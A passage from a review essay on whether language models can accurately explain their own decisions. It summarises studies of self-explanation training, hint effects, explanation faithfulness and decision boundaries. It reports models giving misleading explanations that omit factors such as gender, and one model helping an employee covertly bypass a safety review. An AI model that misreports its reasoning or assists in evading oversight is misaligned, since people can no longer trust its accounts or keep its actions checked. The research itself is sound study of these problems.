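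Even if a model's choice and its report have the same cause, that cause might be knowledge about a character. Suppose the model has stored the fact that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, and uses it both to pick his washing machine and to report how much each consideration weighed in his choice. The report then depends on what drove the choice. But a novelist who knows her character's tastes can also choose for him and describe his preferences without examining her own motives. Asking the model about Samsa in the third person would help test for this. If it answered as accurately as when it imagined being him, the first-person question would have added nothing.

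### Choices without instilled weights

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, and to name the feature that mattered most. The study used neither characters nor fine-tuning. Each option had four features, such as efficacy and safety, each set at a low, medium or high level. A regression on earlier choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones. The models named the feature with the strongest influence in the regression 61.0% of the time.

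A simple guesser might identify the strongest influence on a choice nearly as often as the models do. With four features, an option often has only one or two advantages over its rival, and these are easy to see. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would identify the strongest influence roughly 60% to 75% of the time, depending on how often the model prefers the option with more advantages. When the regression had predicted the choice correctly, the models' own answers matched it at most 76% of the time (61.0 ÷ 80.4). The models hardly ever named a deliberately irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, but a sensible guesser would also avoid such features.

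The model and the regression disagreed more often when the two strongest influences were nearly equal (42.0% of cases) than when one clearly dominated (11.0%). To find out which was right, Freedman and Toni took 314 disagreements and deleted one feature at a time from both options. Deleting the feature that the regression had picked changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the feature that the model had named. In these disputed cases, the regression identified the model's motive more accurately than the model did, using only the model's earlier choices.

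## Models trained to explain their own internal computations

Freedman and Toni checked a model's explanations by deleting a feature and seeing whether the choice changed. Researchers can also train a model to state the measured results of such experiments when asked. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model will learn to explain its own internal workings more accurately than a different model given the same training can explain them. The study first appeared in November 2025, and its models had about 8 billion weights, except one with 70 billion.

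Each experiment has a target model, which stays fixed, and an explainer, which the researchers fine-tune. When a model explains itself, the explainer starts as a copy of the target. Training then changes the copy, so it ends up describing the model it was before training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. The explainer is a model very closely related to the target, which matters when other related models explain the target equally well.

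*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, hypothesises instead that a model interpreting itself can reach internal variables that nobody could reliably recover by analysing its behaviour from outside. The first version of the hypothesis could be true without this one, just because a model reads activations like its own more easily. In two of the three tasks that follow, the outside model receives activations from the target, so it isn't confined to behaviour.

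### What an internal feature represents

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to some recognisable kind of text. For example, a direction that becomes active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" may represent city names. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. An automated process had already labelled each direction found in Llama 3.1 8B based on the texts that activated it most, and these labels served as the ground truth. The explainer received a direction as if it were a word in its prompt, along with a question about what the direction encoded, and learned to reply with the label.

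Another language model graded how closely each description matched the label for features left out of training. The researchers also tried whole activations from ordinary text. These have no labels, so the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation would be strong.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity of its activations to the target's | Match with labels | Score on whole activations |
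|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | (identical at the start) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation trained first | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation started at random | not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |

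The scores slightly understate the explainers' accuracy because some of the labels are wrong. One direction was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label described technical terms about computing. The explainer correctly described the direction as responding to comparisons and contrasts. A person reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer.

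If the hypothesis were strictly true, the target model would explain itself better than any other model could. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, did just as well on both measures. In a smaller test with Gemma 2 9B as the target, the instruction-trained version described the target's features better than the target did (57.1 against 43.5).

Models more distant from the target generally did worse, and greater ability didn't make up for the distance. Llama 3.1 70B is much more capable than the target, but its activations contain twice as many numbers, so it needed a learned translation between the two. It scored 12.6 on whole activations when the translation started at random, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the translation to align the two models' activations. Since the 70B model was the same in both cases, a large part of its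 deficit came from the translation.

Li and colleagues count the link between similarity and accuracy as evidence for privileged access. Singh and colleagues think it shows only an advantage that follows from the architecture, since a model necessarily computes in its own system of representations, while any other model must first align its system with the target's. This seems the better reading of the feature results, because a closely related model matched the target when given only the direction in its prompt. The advantage over distant models still has practical value. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, and Qwen between 24% and 66%.

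Explaining a motive also requires a step that describing a feature doesn't. A model explaining why it recommended some headphones would have to find out which of its internal states had influenced the recommendation, whereas researchers who ask for a feature description choose the direction and give it to the explainer.

### The effect of swapping activations

The second task was to predict how replacing a model's internal activations would affect its output. For example, a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The experimenters replace its activation at one position, across a block of layers, with the activation from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the output changes to "Italy". Researchers call this activation patching, and they used the measured output as the ground truth. The explainer was given the text, the position, the layers and the new activation.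 To be fully correct, it had to predict both whether the output would change and what it would be.

As in the self-prediction experiment, each model did better on itself than the other model did. Qwen3-8B was fully correct about itself in 64.0% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B was correct about Qwen in 54.1%. Llama was correct about itself in 48.6% of cases, and Qwen was correct about Llama in 41.7%.

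The researchers also trained explainers without showing them the new activation. Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself, and Llama 45.2%, so most of the score came from the text and from regularities in which positions and layers tend to matter. This also makes the alignment argument less convincing here than it was for features. An explainer that receives no activation has nothing to translate, yet Qwen without the activation predicted Qwen better than Llama did with it. The unfamiliar activation may have made Llama's predictions worse, but the study didn't test Llama on Qwen without it. Otherwise, Qwen's advantage must have come from processing the sentence as the target did. A near-copy might have had the same advantage, but this task didn't include one.

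### Benchmarks that need no access to the target

Related research trains or prompts one model, a verbaliser, to put another model's activations into words. Barez and colleagues cite, as evidence against privileged access, a finding that standard benchmarks for this "can be solved without access to target-model internals at all". The source of that finding, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower claim about some benchmarks from earlier work, chiefly six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses.

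On these questions, the researchers compared two verbalisation methods with a model that saw the target's input text but not its activations. Averaged over the six sets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% from the text alone, 64% with the trained method and 38% with the other. For Ministral 8B, the scores were 68% from the text, 61% with the trained method and 27% with the other. The text-only results are not very surprising, because anyone who reads "United States" and knows about currencies can answer "dollar". The researchers then reconstructed the input text from the target's activations and answered from the reconstruction. On most of the sets this worked about as well as the trained method, so a verbaliser might succeed just by recovering the text.

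To find out whose knowledge the verbalisers were using, Millicent Li and colleagues taught only the target facts about invented people with invented countries and foods. Neither method recovered any of these facts. In a reversed test, only the verbaliser had learned about the invented people, and it gave the answers it had been taught 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the higher scores suggest that the verbaliser was describing its own knowledge.

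The criticism applies more to some self-explanation experiments than to others. In the feature task, the direction is the only evidence about what it represents, so a model can't infer the answer from the text. The scores without the activation show that most of the answer can be inferred from the text in the patching task. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. They also cite a null result on ordinary behaviour, in which tools for reading activations didn't help predict what models would do.

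### Whether a hint changed the answer

The third task concerns the cause of a particular choice. Li and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, and added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: The answer is B". They recorded the target's answer with and without the hint. If removing the hint changed the answer, the hint counted as a motive under the usual counterfactual test. The explainer received only the text of the question and hint, and had to say how the answer would change, if at all, without the hint. For example, it might say that the answer would change to C or remain B.

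Binder and colleagues found that training in self-prediction didn't carry over to hints. Training directly on hints was much more effective. Before this training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in two-thirds of cases. After training on about 12,600 examples, Qwen's explanations were fully correct 83.4% of the time.

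| Target | Explainer | Fully correct | Whether the answer changes | The answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |

The "whether the answer changes" column gives equal weight to changed and unchanged cases, so a model gains little by always giving the more common reply. The self-advantage in fully correct explanations is about 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Qwen explained better overall, but it explained Llama less accurately than Llama explained itself.

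However, Qwen's large advantage may have little to do with hints. To explain a hint's effect, a model must predict what the target would answer without the hint and whether the target would follow it. It can predict the first by working out its own answer to the question. The second was almost constant for Qwen. A random hint agrees with the answer a model would have given anyway about a quarter of the time, so it can change about 75% of answers at most. Hints changed 66.6% of Qwen's answers in the test set, so Qwen followed roughly nine in ten of the hints that disagreed with its original answer. Anyone who knew Qwen's unhinted answers and assumed that it always followed the hint would be fully correct about 92% of the time. This is better than Qwen did, and it requires no knowledge of how a hint affected any particular question.

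Llama's results are more informative about the hint's influence. The researchers gave Llama a weaker hint, "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B", which changed 37% of its answers, or about half of those where the hint disagreed with its original answer. No simple rule would predict which answers changed. Llama could often predict whether its answer would change, scoring 74.2, but Qwen, trained on Llama's record, scored 71.3 on the same question. Llama's small advantage seems to have come mostly from better predicting what it would answer without the hint.

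These results show that training can make a model's account of a motive fairly accurate. They are weaker evidence of privileged access, because each target had only one outside model for comparison, and it came from a different family. The same two models showed no self-advantage in *Would this change your answer?*, so the advantage may also depend on what the experimenters change.

### When behaviour changes and the training labels do not

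As a model learns to explain its behaviour, the behaviour drifts, and the explanations it is learning go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) uses this drift to examine whether such a model ends up describing its old or new behaviour.

They mainly studied Qwen3-8B. First, they recorded its answers to MMLU questions with and without hints, and wrote the corresponding explanations. They then fine-tuned the model on those explanations while holding its answers close to the original ones. Training minimised

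−average of log *p*(explanation of the original model | question) + λ × (drift from the original model's answers),

where λ sets how strongly the training resists drift. After training, the model still gave the same pair of answers as the original on only about 80% of new questions.

Suppose the original model answered A when a hint pointed to A, and B without the hint. Its training label is therefore that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. If it has stored the description it was taught, or can infer only what the labels imply, it will still report that the answer would change. If its explanation depends on how it now answers, it will report that the answer would remain B, which contradicts its training. Outdated labels distinguish these two possibilities, which would lead to the same reply if the labels were up to date.

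The trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, its explanations matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases. The effect also appeared in two other tasks. The same measure was 82% in a task where a system prompt could change the model's verdict on who was to blame in a Reddit story, and 63% in one where a user's stated role could change whether the model refused a request. Refusal is a property of a whole written response, so the lower figure is consistent with models' difficulty in simulating long outputs. Guo and colleagues replicated the hint result on four other models, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

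The new behaviour might simply have been easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a second copy of the original Qwen to explain the first trained model, using labels that described the first model's current behaviour. Earlier comparisons had no outside model that was so closely related to the first and had the same kind of training on the same questions. The second model explained the first correctly 78.5% of the time, nearly 10 points below the first model's accuracy about itself, even though only the second model's labels were up to date. The second model also explained its own behaviour better than the first model's.

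Self-simulation would produce this pattern, with the outsider going wrong where its answers differ from the target's. Similarity to the target therefore still determines how well an outsider does. But similarity doesn't explain how the target came to describe behaviour that none of its labels described, so the result is better evidence of privileged access than an ordinary gap between two models.

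Training Qwen to give explanations based on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, did not move Qwen's answers towards Llama's. They would be expected to move if training on explanations pulled a model's answers into line with what it said. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour after this training better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

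In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's behaviour directly by teaching it answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without training it on explanations for them. The model then explained how hints affected its answers to those questions with 90.5% accuracy. On new nonsense questions, for which it had learned no answers, it was 79.8% accurate. It usually followed the hint on these, so a correct explanation had to name the arbitrary letter it would otherwise have chosen, which general knowledge can't supply. A version of the model without the nonsense training explained this model's behaviour only at chance level.

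Guo and colleagues also looked for a link inside the model between answering and explaining. They swapped activations between questions with the same hint, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained with no resistance to drift and 0.20 in the original model. This is incomplete evidence against causal bypassing, because an explanation also has to state the answer the model would give without the hint. For that answer, the effects were correlated when the researchers swapped activations in only one of the two directions, and they can't explain the difference.

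The researchers don't yet know when a model's explanations will follow its current behaviour. When nothing limited the model's drift, it explained its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. When the researchers randomly corrupted some labels, the explanations followed current behaviour only if at least 70% of the labels agreed with that behaviour. Yet they still did so after training on Llama's labels, which agreed much less often. The effect was also larger at high learning rates, where the model drifted furthest from its labels, and it didn't appear with small LoRA adapters. Without explanation training, the original Qwen explained itself correctly only 14% to 18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt.

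Each trained model also learned about only one kind of cue, and the question always named it. The customer who asks why an assistant recommended some headphones doesn't know that the headphones' position in the list may have mattered. To answer her, the assistant would have to identify the cause from everything in the prompt, which none of the trained models had to do.

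## Whether a model's own explanation predicts its decisions better than an outsider's

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for open-ended explanations of their decisions, without suggesting a cause or training them to explain themselves. They ran the experiments in January 2026 on the Gemini 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Qwen 3 families, all of which now have successors.

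The test by Mayne and colleagues assumes that a good explanation of one decision should help a reader predict the next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had already tested this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then said it would not be hard to find pork belly there. On yes-or-no questions, what readers inferred from the explanations matched the models' real answers about 80% of the time. But readers who hadn't seen the explanations might have guessed almost as well. Mayne and colleagues therefore also measured how well predictors do without the explanation, and counted only the improvement over that.

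### From one decision to the next

The 7,000 question pairs come in equal numbers from seven datasets. Six are tables of cases about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh contains dilemmas for a self-driving car.

One question describes a saleswoman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree, an entry-level job, low pay and less than three years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would leave soon and identified her short tenure as the strongest risk factor. The researchers then took a second case from the same dataset, which could differ from the first in at most two respects. This employee had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years.

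A second model, the predictor, saw both descriptions and GPT-5.2's first answer, and guessed its answer to the second question. It guessed once without GPT-5.2's explanation and once with it. GPT-5.2 answered the second question in a separate run, so the researchers could check the guesses. They averaged accuracy over five predictors and calculated a score called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

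NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same score. A negative score means the predictors did better without the explanations.

An explanation's score can fall because the model has become easier to predict without it, even if the explanation is no worse. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports training Llama to behave as its explanations said it would. The accuracy of predictors who hadn't read the explanations rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the explanations to improve predictions.

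### How much the explanations help

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

Part of this gain came from correcting the predictors' bias toward expecting answers to change. Without explanations, the three weaker predictors wrongly expected a change in 30% to 39% of the cases where a model's answer stayed the same. Explanations roughly halved that rate. An explanation could do this by making a case sound clear-cut, without identifying what decided it. The two stronger predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations,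 compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

Predictors may also ignore useful information. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines a related test in which language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The predictors seemed mostly to classify the texts themselves, and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. One explanation method described the class "dentist" with words about teeth and dentistry, and another used words about professors and PhDs, yet both had the same average score on a task that involved dentists. If the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study did the same, the NSG scores understate how much useful information the explanations contain.

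Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. So for both models, the explanations provided less than half of the possible improvement in predictions.

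The average NSG also varied by subject: it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a reader would have predicted its choices better by ignoring its reasons.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

A sensible explanation might help predictors no matter which model wrote it, so none of these scores shows privileged access. The researchers tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

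Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, also predicted that the saleswoman would leave, but it stressed that her pay was low for someone of her age and education. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction for the second employee, but Sonnet did not. All five predictors were right about each model when they read that model's explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

The average difference was much smaller than this example suggests. The main comparison used the top three models in each family.

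| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with outside explanations | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

In every model family, a model's own explanations clearly improved predictions more than an outsider's did. This was true even when the outsider was the stronger model, so superior general ability can't explain the advantage. But the outsider's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Since the predictors were already right about 72% of the time without any explanation, reading a model's own explanation instead of an outsider's gave them only about 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred.

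Differences this small could depend on the choice of predictors. According to the paper's main text, the researchers left out predictors from both the target's family and the explainer's. But the formulas in the appendix leave out only the explainer's family, which would mean that slightly different groups of predictors scored the two kinds of explanation.

### Reasoning that the outsider cannot read

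Most of these models write a reasoning trace before they respond. If GPT-5.2 writes in its trace that the saleswoman's short tenure is worrying, it can repeat this in its explanation, whereas Sonnet can draw only on its own trace. The uplift could then come from this difference in evidence.

Gemma 3 models don't write a separate trace, so Gemma's uplift of 1.7 points can't come from one. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection. The uplift was the smallest of the five, and it fell to 0.8 points (0.1 to 1.4) when they included the smallest Gemma model.

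The uplift also appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 served as each other's outsiders. With reasoning off, it was 3.4 points for Sonnet and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, though the GPT-5.2 figure is imprecise (4.5 to 13.2). With reasoning on, the uplifts were between 4.7 and 6.6 points, and more reasoning didn't consistently increase them. A private reasoning trace is therefore unlikely to fully explain the uplift.

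Models can still reason in writing with the trace switched off, because the researchers randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. When the explanation comes first, it is itself a kind of trace, and the answer depends on it. The explanation can then be accurate without drawing on any earlier decision.

The researchers also gave predictors the full traces of the Qwen 3 models in place of their explanations. The traces consistently helped less. They averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, and the researchers asked for the most important factors only in the explanations. The traces may still have contained the relevant information, since the models may have written better explanations by summarising them.

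### Principles that the next case overturns

An explanation counts as highly misleading in this study if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. The share of such explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the proprietary models the paper lists. These figures include cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so the explanations didn't cause all of the errors.

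In one of the driving dilemmas, a car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. Each group includes two doctors and an executive. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that keeping to the current trajectory "is generally preferred over swerving", and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians even if they are crossing illegally.

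The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. Both of GPT-5.2's reasons still favoured the barrier, but this time it chose to swerve, killing the four men on the crossing to save the four women in the car. By the usual counterfactual test, gender appears to have been a motive in the first choice, and the explanation doesn't mention it. However, each choice was a single response, so GPT-5.2 may have switched by chance if it was almost indifferent between the options.

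Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. It defended the first with a principle of "not taking active measures" to harm others, then broke that principle with the second. Two models from different companies gave much the same respectable reason, and for both it failed to predict the second choice. This recalls the job-applicant study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which participants and observers made similar errors about what had influenced a judgment. If models explain their moral choices from shared ideas about what makes a good reason, a model's own explanation should predict its decisions little better than an outsider's. In the driving dilemmas, the uplift was only 0.9 points, the lowest for any dataset.

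Other explanations leave out something that affected the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed its prediction for a woman who was Black and divorced but otherwise the same, although its explanation hadn't mentioned race or marital status. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered. Across the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. They seem to come more from the models' trouble describing how they used relevant information than from a general tendency to hide a bias.

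The score also gives no credit for admitting that a choice was arbitrary. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had picked one of two equivalent outcomes only because it had to choose. The researchers would have had to ask the same question many times to find out whether this was true.

### Finding the point where an answer changes

An earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), had much less favourable results. It asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to explain a prediction by changing the case so that they would have predicted the opposite. For example, a model that had valued a house at less than $1.5 million had to describe a similar house that it would value above that amount.

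The researchers built three small datasets, about income, house prices and heart disease, that contained every combination of values for two to four features. They then recorded each model's prediction for every case, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset. From these predictions, they could identify exactly where a model's answers changed (its decision boundary) and the smallest change to any case that would change the model's answer.

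When the researchers didn't ask for a small change, the models usually reversed their predictions by changing far too much. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. When it had to make a house expensive enough to reverse the prediction, 46% of the time it described the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone could have guessed that o3 would value such a house highly, so the answer reveals almost nothing about what led to the original prediction.

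When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most models changed too little. On the income questions, average success fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all datasets, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Difficulty measuring distances doesn't explain these failures, at least for the stronger models. In a separate test, o3 always identified which of four cases was closest to a given one. Unstable predictions don't explain them either. Of the changes that failed for Llama 3.3 70B on the income questions, 91.4% still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task.

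A more likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict themselves. The researchers found no attempt at self-prediction in 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which often wrote as though it were describing some other system's boundary. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Later models still make mistakes of this kind. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both said adding a short misleading claim to an arithmetic problem wouldn't change their answer, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini's in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 said that a request for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" wouldn't affect whether its code used loops, but all five programs it then wrote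 used loops. Overall, the models' predictions were somewhat better than those of a rule that ignores the details of each question. Training the models to predict the effects of such edits helped, but it didn't give them a consistent advantage over outsiders.

Mayne's two results are compatible, because a model can describe which way a feature shifts its answer without being able to identify how much the feature must change to alter that answer. Suppose a model predicts a high income for graduates over 34. If it explains that a woman's age and degree suggest a high income, a reader can guess that it would predict a low income for a teenager without a degree. The reader won't learn that the age cutoff is 34, and the model may not be able to report it.

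The 2026 test required only the first kind of knowledge. Each predictor had to choose between two answers to a given case, and the datasets grouped ages into broad bands such as 25 to 54. The 2025 test used single years of age from 17 to 96, and the model had to find the right case itself. Its near-perfect success with large changes suggests that it could generally identify the right direction. Even in the easier 2026 test, the predictors were wrong about 18% of the time after reading GPT-5.2's explanations.

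The 2025 study also didn't compare the models with an outside model. It shows that models describe their own boundaries inaccurately, but it doesn't show whether they have privileged access to those boundaries, because an outside model might have done even worse.

### Access or shared beliefs

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that is "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior", but their comparison is too weak to support this. Each outside model had explained only its own answer, and the researchers reused that explanation because the target had given the same answer. An outsider that had read fifty of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might well have inferred how heavily the model weighed tenure, just as Freedman and Toni's regression recovered models' priorities from their earlier choices. Without such an outsider, the uplift doesn't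 show that a model has an advantage in explaining itself over another model with the same evidence.

The uplift could also come from a match in background beliefs. If GPT-5.2 believes that new employees are the most likely to leave, that belief will affect its predictions about both employees, and GPT-5.2 will also express it when assessing the first. The prompts made this easy by calling for a "detailed assessment" that discussed risk factors as well as how the information had influenced the decision. GPT-5.2 could therefore have written most of its explanation by thinking about employees, without examining how it had decided.

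As with self-prediction, a small difference between models could produce the whole gap. If nine out of ten outside explainers shared the target's relevant beliefs and did as well as the target, and the tenth scored 30 points lower, the target's uplift would be 3 points, the same as Qwen's.

A match in style is harder to assess. A model that uses emphatic wording may also be less likely to change its answer, and predictors could use that wording as a cue. But each predictor was given only one explanation at a time, so it had little chance to learn a particular model's style.

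Explanations from closely related models would help to distinguish privileged access from similar beliefs or style. All six Qwen 3 models answered the same questions, so the researchers could replace Qwen3-32B's explanations with Qwen3-14B's wherever the two models gave the same answer. If the uplift disappeared, similar beliefs or style would be enough to explain it. If the uplift remained, and was larger than the difference between two explanations by the same model, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

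Stating a belief that drives one's choices might still count as a kind of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues describe a philosophical view, which they attribute to Alex Byrne, that a person finds out whether she believes something by considering whether it is true, without having to observe the belief itself. On this view, GPT-5.2 could know why it expected the saleswoman to leave by considering what makes employees leave. Its explanation would accurately identify a motive and would be useful to a customer who didn't already know what GPT-5.2 believed.

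But this method works only for considerations the model regards as relevant. It won't reveal a habit of choosing whatever is listed first, just as thinking about the ethics of swerving didn't lead GPT-5.2 to mention the genders of the people it would kill.

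## A test on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

In August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three researchers at Anthropic moved beyond planted cues in *Would this change your answer?*. They searched models' replies to ordinary prompts for surprising behaviour, found its causes by experiment, and trained models to predict the results of those experiments. A second model given the same training predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did.

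### From an odd answer to its cause

Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. About 9% come from other collections that involve system prompts or software tools. The researchers' automated pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, without a reasoning trace.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. The question stays the same from then on.
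3. Opus edits the prompt to find the cause. After each edit, the target answers 30 more times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every response. Opus runs 10 to 15 of these experiments and writes an explanation.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

One prompt contains a 50-line script that animates rain and asks what it does. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed that this call returns 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

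Karvonen and colleagues use such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They drop the claims in between because, with 30 responses to each version, chance alone can easily move the rate by 10 points. The table applies these thresholds to some of the edits Opus tried.

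| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 points | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 points | Dropped |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 points | Dropped |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% | 13 points | False |
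| Remove all the other code | 93% | 7 points | False |

A predictor can't do well just by rejecting far-fetched claims, because Opus thought even the false ones were worth testing. But the thresholds leave out moderate influences. Asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error, yet Opus listed reluctance to point out a bug as a refuted hypothesis in its written explanation. The researchers expected some of Opus's explanations to be partly wrong, so they scored predictions only against the measured changes.

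The parameter names pass the counterfactual test for a motive, but a mistake about a range is hardly a choice. Other investigations come closer to identifying a motive. In one, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and Opus traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in their summary for Anthropic's website that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and unusual choices in short stories. The results are therefore evidence about what models know of the causes of their behaviour in general, and only partly about motives.

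### Learning to predict the effect of an edit

The researchers turned the claims into yes-or-no training questions. Each question comes at the end of the target's own conversation, states the behaviour and how often it occurred, and asks whether a described edit would change that rate by at least 30 points. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 questions about itself, all drawn from investigations by Opus. Since a small model might just learn some of Opus's judgment from these questions, they also had the much larger Qwen3.5 397B investigate itself and trained it on 40,368 questions from those investigations.

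Both models became much better at predicting which edits would change their behaviour in conversations they hadn't trained on. The improvement carried over to prompts from PETRI, a tool that uses one AI model to test another for misbehaviour in staged scenarios.

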